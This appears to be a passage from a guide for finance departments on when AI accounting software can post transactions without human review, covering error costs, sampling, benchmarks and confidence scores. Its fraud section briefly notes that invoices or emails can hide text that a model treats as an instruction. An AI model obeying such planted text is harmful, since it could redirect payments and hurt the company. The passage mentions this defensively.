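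Bartolucci and Vivo show that overloaded reviewers have good reason to let more items through unchecked, because each check holds up more work. For a finance department, that could mean items get the least scrutiny at month-end, when the queue is longest. It is better to drop the reviews that cost more than they save. An employee who no longer checks card purchases, for example, has time to phone suppliers to confirm their bank details.

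### One mistake repeated 1,200 times

The main objection to the formula is that averages hide correlated errors, which share a cause and so affect many items at once. Suppose a company pays for 400 software subscriptions at $250 a month each, and its AI software records them as an asset instead of an expense. After three months, this one mistake has misclassified $300,000 and overstated reported profit by the same amount.

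Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors. The wholesaler's software would average 300 a month if it made unrelated mistakes on 3% of transactions, and also if it had a 3% chance each month of miscoding all 10,000. The formula therefore treats these two systems as equally good. But in the first case, the monthly count would usually fall between 265 and 335. In the second, about two years in three would have no errors, and in each of the other years, every entry in at least one month would be wrong.

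The calculation also assumes that each error costs the same no matter how many others occur with it. At $40 each, the 1,200 miscoded subscription payments would cost $48,000. That estimate may be too high, since an accountant who finds the cause can probably correct them all with one entry. It may also be far too low, because scattered errors partly cancel out, while these all inflate profit, perhaps by enough to mislead a lender.

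The company also can't rely on its old error rate. If the subscriptions were among the wholesaler's 10,000 monthly transactions, and the software miscoded the usual 3% of the others, the overall error rate would be 6.9%. That is above the 6.25% break-even rate, so the company should have been reviewing every transaction. It wouldn't have known this, because it measured the 3% before the mistake began.

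Deming's rule for factories has the same weakness. Papadakis, who analysed how the rule worked in several manufacturing cases, says it relies on the critical assumption that someone monitors the process continuously and that no batch comes from a period when the process was out of control.

Software that follows fixed rules can repeat a mistake as efficiently as AI can. On Christmas Day 2021, a scheduling fault led the Spanish bank Santander to duplicate 75,000 payments from 2,000 of its UK business customers (Harty, 2021, *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*). The duplicates totalled £130 million of the bank's own money, or about £1,700 each. A person reviewing them one at a time could easily have approved them all, because each copied a legitimate payment.

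One advantage of correlated errors is that finding one can lead to the rest. Suppose the wholesaler commits all its card purchases automatically but has an employee check 100 random transactions a month, at a total cost of $150. If 400 of the 10,000 transactions share a mistake, and the employee has a 60% chance of noticing it each time it appears, the employee has a 91% chance of catching it within the month. Each review costs more than it saves on the item reviewed, but sampling can still be worth its cost because one discovery may let the company correct hundreds of entries.

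### Limits on unreviewed amounts

Sampling makes it likely that someone finds a repeated mistake, and dollar limits cap how large the total error can grow before then. The natural starting point for these limits is materiality, the size at which a misstatement could influence someone relying on the accounts. Suppose the wholesaler sets materiality at $200,000 a year. It might then require approval for any item above $5,000 and stop auto-commit for a supplier once unreviewed entries reach $25,000 in a quarter. It could also stop auto-commit for an account once unreviewed entries reach $100,000 in a quarter, half the material amount, to leave room for errors elsewhere.

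Each $250 subscription would be within the item limit. If all 400 came from one supplier, the supplier limit would stop the software after the first 100. If they came from 400 different suppliers, only the account limit would stop it, at the end of the first month, with $100,000 misclassified instead of $300,000.

The length of the period matters as much as the amount. A monthly limit of $100,000 would have let the whole $300,000 through, because the limit would have reset just as the software reached it. A company can avoid this by resetting the limit only after someone reviews a sample of the entries.

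Santander's duplicates would have passed most limits on individual payments too. A cap on the day's total, set slightly above the value of the bank's scheduled payments, would have been much more likely to stop them.

Limits on amounts leave several gaps:

- A change to a supplier's bank details has no amount to count against a limit.
- An invoice that the software fails to record uses up none of the limit, so missing expenses can accumulate unnoticed.
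- A fraudster who learns the item limit can submit several smaller invoices.
- A mistake that affects many suppliers and accounts can add up to a material sum without reaching the limit for any of them.

An overall limit would close the last gap, but it would also interrupt routine work. If the wholesaler's transactions average $250, its software posts $2.5 million a month and would reach a $200,000 limit on the second working day. A limit also only pauses the software, so the mistake will continue if the person who lifts the pause doesn't look for a common cause.

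### Costs that resist pricing

Baudin's reservation about Deming's rule is that the cost of accepting a defect is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to put a number on. Finance departments have the same difficulty quantifying damage to their reputation with suppliers. A supplier paid late three times may start asking for payment in advance, or serve other customers first when stock is short.

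The company doesn't always need to know exactly what an error costs. Lijo prefers to calculate the error cost at which the decision changes, and let readers judge whether their own cost is higher or lower. In the break-even formula, that cost is c / (p × d). Suppose AI software answers suppliers' questions about disputed invoices, 2% of its answers are wrong, and a $6 review catches 75% of those. Review is then worth its cost if a wrong answer does more than $400 of damage. A manager may not know what a supplier's goodwill is worth, but can probably say whether offending the only maker of an important product would cost more than $400.

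Some harms should stop the software from committing an item, however favourable the average looks. Breaking the law is the clearest case. A company has no right to pay a recipient under sanctions just because the expected fine is smaller than the cost of checking. Lonkar proves that a system can have the best weighted average and still fail completely on a critical measure. A company can guard against this by setting a maximum rate for each critical kind of error before testing, then comparing averages only among systems that meet every limit. Factories have long made similar exceptions. An inspection handbook from Western Electric, the American telephone manufacturer, says that sampling is usually more economical, but that inspectors commonly check every unit when a defect could injure someone.

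A veto also makes sense when one loss could ruin the company. Suppose an action has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million. A review that catches 80% of such errors prevents $800 of loss on average, so a $900 review costs more than it saves. A wholesaler with $4 million in capital should still pay for it, because the loss would bankrupt the company and leave it unable to benefit from skipping later reviews.

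Vetoes have to be narrow to be useful. Almost any ledger entry could contribute to an incorrect tax return, and a company that vetoed every entry with some remote legal risk would end up reviewing all 10,000 transactions again. It is better to name the action and the harm, such as releasing a payment that sanctions screening has flagged, and to use the formula for late payments and awkward emails.

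Even when payments require human approval, a reviewer who catches 80% of the prohibited ones still lets one in five through. The company therefore also needs a fixed block that neither the software nor the reviewer can override alone.

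## Deciding which categories of decision are systematic enough

The break-even formula needs an error rate, and some accounting decisions don't have a reliable one. If two qualified accountants would record the same roof repair differently, nobody can say how often software gets roof repairs wrong. If a supplier changed its billing last month, last year's error rate was measured on invoices the supplier no longer sends. A company should ask whether a category of decision is systematic before it relies on the formula.

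### Four tests

A category is systematic if it passes four tests:

- Consistency: like cases get like treatment, so two items with the same relevant facts get the same answer.
- Agreement: qualified people who look at an item separately reach the same answer.
- Stability: the pattern that held in past months still holds.
- Independent record: a document or fact from another source can show that an answer was wrong.

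AI software can fail the consistency test even when the company's policy is clear. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) measured how often five language models repeated the same output on financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition. At the lowest randomness setting, two small models were consistent every time, while a much larger one was consistent only 12.5% of the time. Database queries stayed stable even with some randomness added, but answers based on retrieved documents drifted 25% to 75% of the time. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so a company needs the other three tests as well.

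Deciding which cases are alike takes accounting knowledge, because similar wording is a poor guide. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) used a language model to measure the similarity of invoices from a dataset with 42 account categories. Before the model was trained on the task, its scores for pairs of invoices in the same account overlapped with its scores for pairs in different accounts. The scores overlapped for purchases and for light, heat and power, but accountancy fees were distinct from other accounts.

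According to the same study, the UK has no standard ledger, and each software package has its own convention for account codes. Two good accountants may therefore disagree only because they learned different conventions. The company should first write down its own policy, then test whether people who know it agree.

A company can test how systematic a category of decision is by giving two accountants the same 100 maintenance invoices and asking each to sort them into repairs and improvements without conferring. Suppose they agree on 90. If each calls 90% of the invoices repairs, they would agree on 82 by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance and gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Disagreement also limits how accurate any software can appear. On each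 of the ten disputed invoices, it can match only one of the two accountants, so its average score against the pair can't exceed 95%.

To test stability, an accountant can write down the pattern from the first nine months of a year and check whether it gives the right answers for the last three. The accountant should also ask what could end the pattern and whether the company would find out in time. Software can help by comparing each new invoice with the supplier's history. The Paypers reports that BILL, a payments platform for smaller businesses, flagged about $1.5 billion of customer payments in its 2026 fiscal year. That total includes activity that was only unusual as well as simple mistakes, so it isn't a count of errors. An invoice that breaks the pattern should still go to a person, because it no longer belongs to the stable category.

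An independent record has to come from someone who did not produce the item. If a buyer writes the purchase order after the invoice arrives and copies the amount across, the two documents will always agree, even if the supplier charged too much.

### Frequent, low-value and easy decisions

Companies often automate a task because it is frequent, low in value or easy, but a task can be all of these without being systematic. A sales team may submit 200 restaurant bills a month, and whether a meal counts as staff travel or client entertainment can depend on who was there. Receipts don't show this, so collecting more of them won't help. If employees coded past bills inconsistently, a model trained on those records will learn the inconsistency.

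The size of a payment doesn't determine whether the decision is systematic. A $90,000 quarterly rent payment can be entirely systematic, while a $30 lunch may not be. Size affects how much an error costs, which the break-even formula already takes into account.

A decision can also be easy only for someone who knows a fact the software lacks. A warehouse manager can say at once whether a $6,000 motor replaced a broken one or was for a new conveyor, but the invoice may list only "motor". Conversely, dividing an insurance premium among 40 branches by floor area is tedious for a person and easy to get wrong, but it is systematic because everyone who starts with the same floor areas gets the same result.

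### Eight decisions compared

The table applies the four tests to common accounting decisions. The results are judgments based on ordinary accounting practice, and a company's own policies could change some of them.

| Decision | Systematic? | What decides it | What software can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | Yes, while the lease terms last | Passes all four tests | Post the entry, and stop if the amount changes or the lease ends |
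| Invoice that matches its order and delivery | Yes, for goods that someone counted | Passes all four tests | Approve exact matches and refer the rest |
| Bank-to-ledger match | Yes, if only one entry fits | Passes all four tests; ambiguous matches fail on independent record | Clear unique matches and list the candidates for others |
| First invoice from a new supplier | No | Stability: there is no pattern yet | Extract the data, look for duplicates and draft the coding |
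| Repair or capital improvement | No | Agreement | Apply a minimum amount and collect the work records |
| Estimated accrual | Only while billing stays regular | Stability | Calculate the estimate and later compare it with the bill |
| Revenue recognition | Simple sales, yes; bundled contracts, no | Agreement | Record delivered sales and follow a schedule that an accountant has set |
| Bad-debt write-off | No | Independent record | List overdue debts, gather the history and draft the entry |

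A three-way match depends on an accurate delivery count. If a warehouse employee copies "400" from the purchase order instead of counting the cartons, the delivery record is no longer independent, and the match would approve the bill for 400 cartons even if 20 were missing. Services such as consulting often have no delivery record at all, so a company shouldn't assume that permission to auto-commit invoices for matched goods also covers services.

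In bank matching, suppose two customers each owe $4,800 and a $4,800 deposit arrives without a reference. The bank statement doesn't show which customer paid. If the deposit is credited to the wrong one, the company may find out only when it chases the customer who already paid. An invoice number on the deposit would have made the match systematic.

Software that learns from a company's past transactions has particular trouble with new suppliers, because they have no history with the company. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (2025) describes an earlier QuickBooks system that looked for similar businesses in a company's past transactions and used their accounts to choose one for the new business. This method was of limited use to companies with little or no transaction history. The alternative is to use other companies' records, as Xero's "prediction"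 method does.

Classifying work as a repair or an improvement can change profit considerably. If the wholesaler spends $18,000 replacing a third of its warehouse roof and calls the work a repair, this year's profit falls by $18,000. If it calls the work an improvement that will last 15 years, the annual cost is $1,200. Accountants ask whether the work restored the roof or made it better, and often it did both. A company can make part of this category systematic by treating every job under $5,000 as an expense, because the classification of those jobs then depends only on the amount.

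Revenue recognition, which determines when a sale counts as income, also includes both routine decisions and ones that need judgment. When the wholesaler ships cartons under its standard terms, it can record each sale on delivery. But if it sells a packing machine with installation and two years of service for $120,000, an accountant has to decide how many separate promises the contract contains and how much of the price belongs to each. Once the accountant has assigned $24,000 to the service, software can record $1,000 of it each month without further approval.

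A company rarely finds out that it wrote off a debt it could have collected. Once it stops chasing the debt, the customer has little reason to pay, so the debt looks uncollectable whether or not it was. Software trained on past write-offs could therefore appear almost perfectly accurate. A court notice of the customer's bankruptcy is better evidence because it comes from outside the company, and a finance department could reasonably treat debts with such a notice as a separate category.

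### Why systematic categories produce systematic errors

Software that handles similar cases the same way repeats a mistake across all of them, which is how one error put 400 software subscriptions in the wrong account. According to COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), one of the basic characteristics of generative AI is that automation can scale errors along with efficiency. COSO is a joint body of five accounting, finance and auditing associations, best known for its internal control framework.

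A repeated mistake can also be harder to notice than scattered ones. Accountants often look for errors by comparing this month's figures with last month's, and an error of the same size in both months doesn't show up. A clerk coding 400 subscriptions by hand might spread them over several accounts, and someone might notice the inconsistency and ask which account was right.

COSO's case "The Vanishing Accrual" illustrates how a stable pattern can break. An accounting team used generative AI to accrue expenses, meaning to record costs before the bill arrived, based on past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model failed to record the monthly accrual. The team found the omission by comparing the month's figures with what it expected, but the month-end close took longer and the next month's accounts needed an adjustment.

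COSO gives no amounts, but suppose the service costs $12,000 a month and nobody notices the change. Expenses are $12,000 too low in both January and February. The $36,000 invoice arrives in March, making that month's expenses $24,000 too high. The quarter's total is correct, so a quarterly review might find nothing wrong, but a manager who relied on the monthly figures would have had the wrong number every month.

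Approving each item would not have prevented this error, because the model produced no entry for a reviewer to approve or reject. The company needed a list of expected accruals that a person or program could compare with the ones it received. COSO's team added alerts for changed patterns, limits on unexplained differences, and a review of the accrual logic at every month-end.

In another COSO illustration, a purchasing team used generative AI to extract discount terms from supplier contracts. A new contract template worded the terms in an unfamiliar way, and the tool read them as "no discount". A blank field would have prompted someone to check, but "no discount" is a normal answer that would be correct for many contracts. The supplier also has little reason to complain, since it gets paid in full. If the wholesaler lost its $96 carton discount on 50 invoices a year, the misreading would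 cost it $4,800.

The team responded by flagging new templates automatically and checking extraction accuracy for all active suppliers every quarter. In effect, this narrowed the category from "supplier contracts" to "supplier contracts in a format we have tested". COSO presents both cases as illustrations, without naming a company or estimating how often such errors occur, so they are useful for designing tests but can't supply an error rate.

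### When someone gains from an error

The fifth test is whether someone can profit by causing an error. If so, the category can still be unsafe to auto-commit even if it passes the other four tests. Past accuracy predicts future accuracy only if future items resemble past ones, and a fraudster can deliberately choose items that differ.

Suppose the wholesaler's software has updated 500 suppliers' bank details without a mistake, and every request was genuine. That record is good evidence that the software copies account numbers correctly, but it doesn't show how the software would handle a forged request.

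Fraudsters can also keep trying. If a check stops 95% of forged requests, a fraudster who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A fraudster who learns which request worked can then send more like it, so the fraud success rate may rise while the software's measured accuracy on ordinary requests stays the same.

Official figures show that this kind of fraud is common enough to plan for. IC3 recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise for 2025, 10% more than in 2024. Victims linked only about $30 million of that to AI. They may not have recognized AI in other cases, but much of this fraud probably still works without it. IC3's recovery team froze 58% of the money at stake in the cases it took on, but it took on only 3,900 across all types of fraud.

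In the UK, criminals who redirected genuine invoice payments took £41.3 million in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body. That was 4% less than in 2024 and the lowest figure since the series began in 2020. Losses are lower than in the US partly because the US category is broader and includes, for example, fraud by criminals who pose as a chief executive. Business accounts lost £28 million of the UK total in 1,217 cases, or about £23,000 per case.

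Businesses recovered about 38% of what they lost, compared with 71% for personal customers. The UK has required banks to reimburse many fraud victims since October 2024, but the only businesses covered are the smallest, which UK Finance calls micro-businesses, so a mid-sized wholesaler would not be protected.

UK Finance counts these losses as authorized payments, meaning that the victims told their banks to send the money, so the figures don't show that people are better than software at spotting fraud. UK Finance says businesses find such fraud hard to spot because they regularly make large genuine payments. An employee who approves a new account number after reading a convincing email adds little protection.

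A better check relies on a fact that the person asking for the money doesn't control, such as whether the supplier confirms the request when called on a number already on file. IC3 describes another example from April 2025, when a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudster. The receiving bank had frozen the same account a month earlier after a fraud against a home buyer in Missouri. It alerted the city's bank, which issued a recall. The city could not have learned from its own payment history that the account was suspect.

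AI also gives fraudsters new ways to choose the input. COSO mentions fake voices and videos, synthetic records, and prompts written to manipulate a model. An invoice or email can contain hidden text that a person overlooks but a model treats as an instruction. A company can limit the damage by preventing the software that reads outside documents from changing bank details or releasing payments.

The fifth test applies to much more than bank details. If the wholesaler automatically pays any invoice within 2% of the purchase order, a supplier who notices can add 1.9% to every bill. On $500,000 of purchases a year, that comes to $9,500, and every invoice is still paid automatically. An employee who steals a customer's payment can hide the theft by writing off the customer's debt. Even monthly rent fails the test if an email can change the landlord's account number, so the company should assess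 how the rent is coded separately from which account receives it.

### Approving a rule once instead of every item

A person can also approve a fixed rule once and let ordinary software apply it. For example, the wholesaler's rule might record any payment of exactly $9,000 to its landlord's existing account as rent if the payment is made in the first five days of the month and the lease is still running. Anything else goes to a person. Before approving the rule, an accountant can run it on last year's transactions and read every result.

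One approval is enough for a rule when the accountant can predict what it will do next month. But a manager who approves an AI model to "code all travel" can't predict which account it will assign to the next hotel bill.

COSO advises companies to ask whether generative AI is the right tool before they assess its risks, because deterministic automation (software that follows fixed rules) or traditional machine learning is sometimes more reliable. It considers rule-based systems best for repetitive work with stable inputs and predictable outcomes. Those criteria are close to the four tests for a systematic category, so the decisions safest to leave to AI are often ones that rule-based software could handle.

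AI still has an advantage when the right answer is settled but the input varies. A hundred suppliers may lay out their invoices in a hundred ways, and writing a rule for each layout would be a lot of work. A model can instead find the supplier, amount and order number, and a fixed rule can then decide whether the invoice matches the order. A reading error could still lead to the wrong result, but the company would only have to measure how well the model reads invoices, not how well it handles accounting as a whole.

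Rules cost money to write and maintain. Suppose an accountant at $45 an hour spends an hour writing and testing a rule and another hour later that year checking that it still applies, for a total of $90. If the wholesaler's AI software posts transactions without review, the expected loss is $1.20 per transaction (3% × $40). Even a perfect rule would have to cover at least 75 transactions in its first year to pay for itself. A supplier with ten transactions a month would justify a rule, but one with two would not. The real break-even number is probably higher, because AI tends to make fewer mistakes on regular suppliers than on unfamiliar ones.

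By the same calculation, the rent rule isn't worth writing, since it covers only 12 payments a year. It becomes worthwhile if an error would cost much more than $40, such as when a missed rent increase puts the company in breach of its lease. At many small companies, a few dozen rules will cover most transactions, and the remaining suppliers will appear too rarely to justify rules of their own.

Rules also conflict more as their number grows. If one rule codes every payment to Amazon as office supplies and another codes cloud services as software expense, the coding of an Amazon cloud computing bill may depend on which rule runs first. Each rule therefore needs an owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to confirm it still makes sense.

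A narrow rule makes fewer wrong entries but sends more exceptions to people. If rules cover 7,000 of the wholesaler's monthly transactions and 5% of those fail a condition, employees must resolve 350 exceptions. At ten minutes each, the work takes about 58 hours and costs $2,625 a month. An incorrect setting can add many more exceptions. In another of COSO's illustrations, a faulty currency conversion setting in an AI reconciliation system turned many matches into exceptions and delayed the month-end close by two days.

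AI can reduce this work by drafting rules for a person to approve. If the wholesaler's accountants have coded 38 of a supplier's last 40 invoices as packaging, a model can propose a rule that codes that supplier's invoices as packaging and show the two that differed. Those two may be mistakes, or they may be for pallets that the company reuses for years and should record as assets. An accountant can check which once and, if they are for pallets, add a condition for pallets before the rule takes effect.

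## Measuring the error rate and setting the confidence threshold

The wholesaler's 3% error rate is an assumption, and a real company would have to measure its own. Published test scores help show which kinds of accounting work current AI models do badly, but they come from other companies' books, and the firms that publish them often sell a competing product.

### Public tests of AI accounting

In July 2025, Penrose, a New York AI research firm, released AccountingBench, a test in which AI models closed one software company's books month by month for a year. A small mistake in one month could therefore distort every later month's opening balances. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models ended the first month with balances typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Over the year the gap grew to more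 than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Current models may do much better, but the growing gap is still a good reason to test software over several consecutive months.

DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, tests models on 101 short tasks in eight categories, from classifying a bank charge to closing a month, and gives no partial credit. *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* (Chun, 2026), by the company's finance chief, reported a best score of 66%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high* (Bacudo, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 77.3%, and a later DualEntry leaderboard, *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.2%. By late August, Grok 4.5 led 42 models with 84.2%, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (Abaza, 2026).

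These rankings are less precise than they look. The top score, 84.2%, means 85 right answers out of 101, one more than the two models tied for second. Even if the questions were a random sample of accounting work, the true score could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. Claude Opus 4.6 also went from 38.6% on the earlier leaderboard to 80.2% in August, and DualEntry doesn't explain the change. A released model doesn't normally improve that much by itself, so the difference probably came from the questions, the grading or the test setup rather than the model.

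An overall score also combines very different kinds of work. A DualEntry engineer told Accounting Today (*Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*) that a model can score 92% on classifying transactions but only 30% to 40% on creating journal entries. Each category had 13 questions, so those scores mean 12 right answers in the first and four or five in the second. Chun advises finance chiefs who want to automate specific tasks to ask vendors for accuracy on those tasks.

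Digits, another accounting software company, tests models only on choosing the right account for a transaction. In its *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, the best general-purpose model got 81% of 2,000 transactions right, or 87% with added tools, and five models beat the company's human baseline. Digits' own product scored 97.8%.

The human baseline is low partly because the accountants had little information. In an earlier edition of the test, *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026), 12 accountants and graduating accounting students scored 79.1%. They saw each transaction's description and amount, the account on the other side of the entry, and the company's list of accounts. They spent about 34 seconds on each transaction. An employee who knew the business would probably do better.

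The general-purpose models in that edition had equally little information, while Digits' system could use each business's operating data and past coding preferences. Its lead therefore reflects better information and perhaps a better model. Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* reports that an 11-point gap remained in the later test after the general models received added business context. The comparison may also mix old and new results, since PYMNTS's *Digits Adds AI Agents to Accounting Platform* attributes the same 97.8% and 79.1% to an earlier company release.

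Newer models don't reliably do better at this task, so a company shouldn't assume that an upgrade will lower its error rate. A more recent ranking on Digits' website places only GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash above the outsourced accountants, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 below them. The ranking doesn't include individual scores, but Digits says its product is 23% more accurate than the best standalone model. If the product still scores 97.8%, that model scores about 79.5%, slightly less than the earlier best of 81%. In DualEntry's August results, Claude Opus 4.6 beat both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

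Two other tests cover longer tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 tasks in ten simulated businesses, each with an accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs. Experts wrote the grading criteria, and the best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4%. The data firm Mercor built the test with Ramp, so it isn't fully independent of the industry, though it ranks general models, not Ramp's own agents. *FinBalance* (2026) asked models to turn bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts into journal entries and a balance sheet. The best model got the final balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. Scores for coding transactions are much higher, which is consistent with this result because one wrong entry can make the whole balance sheet wrong.

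### Why a benchmark can't supply a company's error rate

The same model's accuracy can vary noticeably between companies' books. Hapke and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash got 72.1% of the full set of 17,792 transactions right, but 78.8% of the 2,000 used for the human comparison. Depending on the business, the model had between 15 and 281 accounts to choose from in the full set, and fewer options usually make the choice easier.

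Company policy can also change the right answer. In one DualEntry question, the model has to classify a $450 payment to Staples, and the expected answer is office supplies or something similar. But if the wholesaler spent the money on a desk, the right category under its policy might be furniture. A model that always answered "office supplies" would pass the test but misclassify the desk under that policy.

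Deployed software also rarely sends every item to the model. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) describes a commercial system that used its model only for items that nobody had coded before. In August, reviewers at three organizations accepted 351 of the model's 1,084 suggestions unchanged, or 32.4%. That rate is not a measure of the whole system's accuracy, because familiar items never reached the model. If past coding correctly handled 90% of items and the model got a third of the rest right, overall accuracy would be about 93%. A buyer who saw only the 93% might let the model post the unfamiliar items too, and two-thirds of those entries would be wrong.

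### Designing a shadow run

A shadow run measures the software's error rate on the company's own work. The software processes real transactions, and the company records and scores the software's decisions without letting them take effect. Employees continue to code the same transactions as before, so the software's mistakes do no damage, though finding them takes effort.

The company should keep the model version, settings and rules the same throughout the run, since a change halfway through would mix two error rates. It should save every answer and confidence score at the moment the software would have acted, and each answer should use only the information available then. The run should include at least one month-end, and preferably a full quarter, because some bills and adjustments appear only every three months.

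Testing the software on last year's finished books is quicker, but it can overstate accuracy because those books contain corrections and notes that nobody had when the transactions arrived. Repeated transactions cause a similar problem when a company trains a model on some of its records and tests it on others. A random split may put one month's telephone bill in the training set and an almost identical one in the test set. The model can then score well by matching the second bill to the first, which doesn't show that it can code a transaction from an unfamiliar supplier.

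*Spend Classification Without Leakage* compared splitting data randomly with splitting it by group, date or supplier. On one dataset, the split method changed which model performed best, so leakage can lead a company to buy the wrong product as well as underestimate its errors. Training on records up to September and testing on October's would come closer to real use.

#### Sampling by category and amount

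Checking every transaction in a shadow run would be expensive, so the company checks a sample. A simple random sample contains very few items from small accounts, where the error rate may be quite different. In one set-up in *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, the model found 97% of accountancy-fee invoices but only 29% of those for stationery and postage. The company should therefore draw a separate sample from each important category.

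It then has to weight the results by each group's share of transactions. Suppose 8,000 of the wholesaler's 10,000 monthly transactions have high confidence scores and 2,000 have low ones. An accountant checks 300 from each group and finds three errors in the first and 33 in the second, so the error rates are 1% and 11%. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11%, or 3%. Pooling the samples would give 36 errors in 600, or 6%, because low-confidence items make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the transactions.

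Large transactions also need to be checked separately. If 50 of the 10,000 transactions are above $5,000, a random sample of 300 will usually contain only one or two of them. The accountant can check all 50 and sample the rest.

The company should count errors both by item and by dollar. Suppose a sample of 300 transactions totals $75,000, and the software put three of them, for $20, $35 and $9,000, in the wrong account. The error rate is 1% by item but 12% by value. *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, an article from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, takes a stricter view based on the same concern, noting that 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 records still leaves ten wrong, and those ten could be critical.

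Auditors sometimes choose samples so that every dollar has the same chance of selection, which brings in more of the large items. This method is good at catching amounts that are too high but poor at catching amounts that are too low. If the software reads a $4,800 invoice as $48, the invoice is a hundred times less likely to enter the sample than if the software had read it correctly. The company can avoid this by selecting according to the amount on the bank statement or purchase order instead of the recorded amount.

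#### Agreeing on the right answers

Two accountants should independently code each item in the sample to establish the right answer. They should do this without seeing the software's answer, which may influence them. A third accountant can resolve disagreements.

Disagreements will be common in some categories. In Digits' human test, three accountants coded each transaction, and in 10.4% of cases no two of them chose the same account. The accountants didn't know the businesses, so a company's own staff should agree more often.

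Some disagreements happen because one person missed something. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people separately looked for defects in 80 of its conversations and disagreed about eight. In seven of those, one person had caught a real defect that the other had missed. A third accountant can resolve these disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

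When both accountants have a reasonable case, the category probably isn't assigned systematically. Dropping the disputed items from the sample can make the error rate look too low, because the software will still encounter such items after release. Suppose the software is wrong on 1% of the clear items and matches the final decision on only half of the disputed ones. If a tenth of all items are in dispute and the company drops them, the measured error rate would be 1%, but the rate in use would be 5.9%. Dropping them is safe only if a rule can recognize the same kind of item in future and send it to a person.

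Two independent checks can also be used to estimate how many errors both accountants missed. Suppose the first accountant finds 12 errors in the software's work, the second finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second accountant caught 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If the second accountant also caught two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 15 in total. The two accountants found 14 between them, so they missed about one. The real total is probably somewhat higher, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other too.

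This work costs more than an ordinary review. If two accountants each spend five minutes on every item, checking 300 items takes 50 hours and costs $2,250 at $45 an hour, not including the time to resolve their disagreements.

### How many items to check

If an accountant checks n random items and finds no errors, the true error rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of n clean items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

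So 300 clean items support an error rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence, and 3,000 support 0.1%. A sample with a few errors supports a higher limit:

| Wrong items found | Upper limit if 300 were checked | Upper limit if 3,000 were checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.57% |

The wholesaler found three errors in its 300 high-confidence items, so it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.6% of that group are wrong. This is well below its break-even rate of 6.25%, so a bigger sample wouldn't change the decision. Even a sample of 48 items would have been enough to support a rate below 6.25% if it had contained no errors. Sample size should depend on how close the error rate is to the break-even rate, not on how many transactions the company has.

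The 1% limit also depends on the accountants catching every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, a sample of 300 with no errors found supports a limit of about 1.7%.

The items must also be drawn at random. Suppose an employee picks ten invoices from each of 30 suppliers, and the software always gets a supplier's invoices all right or all wrong. The sample contains only 30 independent results, not 300, so finding no errors supports only an upper limit of about 10% on the share of suppliers whose invoices the software gets wrong. A random draw avoids this problem for the month it covers.

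Setting separate limits for many categories quickly becomes expensive. To support a 1% error rate in each of 20 accounts, the wholesaler would need at least 300 checked items per account, or 6,000 in total, which would cost $45,000 at the price above. An account with 12 transactions a year would take 25 years to produce 300 items. The company can combine accounts that use similar documents and rules, but staff or a fixed rule should handle any category with too little evidence.

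### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. For example, 90% of the items with a score of 0.90 should be correct. The company can test this by sorting its shadow-run items into bands by score and comparing the average score in each band with the share of correct answers. With calibrated scores, the wholesaler could turn its 6.25% break-even rate directly into a threshold of 0.9375.

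Many confidence scores can't be read as probabilities. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), software that extracted data from financial statements reported an average confidence of 0.781, while a manual check found it 100% accurate. A company that treated the score as a probability would have expected about 22 wrong fields per 100 and might have paid people to look for them. The study describes the scores as deliberately cautious. The manual check was small and covered documents with one consistent layout, so it doesn't show that the software is always right.

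Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence because it lets wrong entries through. A score that is calibrated on average can still be overconfident for some categories of transaction. Suppose 1,000 entries have a score of 0.95, and 950 of them are correct. Of these 1,000 entries, 900 are for regular suppliers and 98% correct, while 100 are for new suppliers and only 68% correct. The average matches the score, but nearly a third of the entries for new suppliers are wrong. The company should therefore test calibration within each category it plans to commit automatically.

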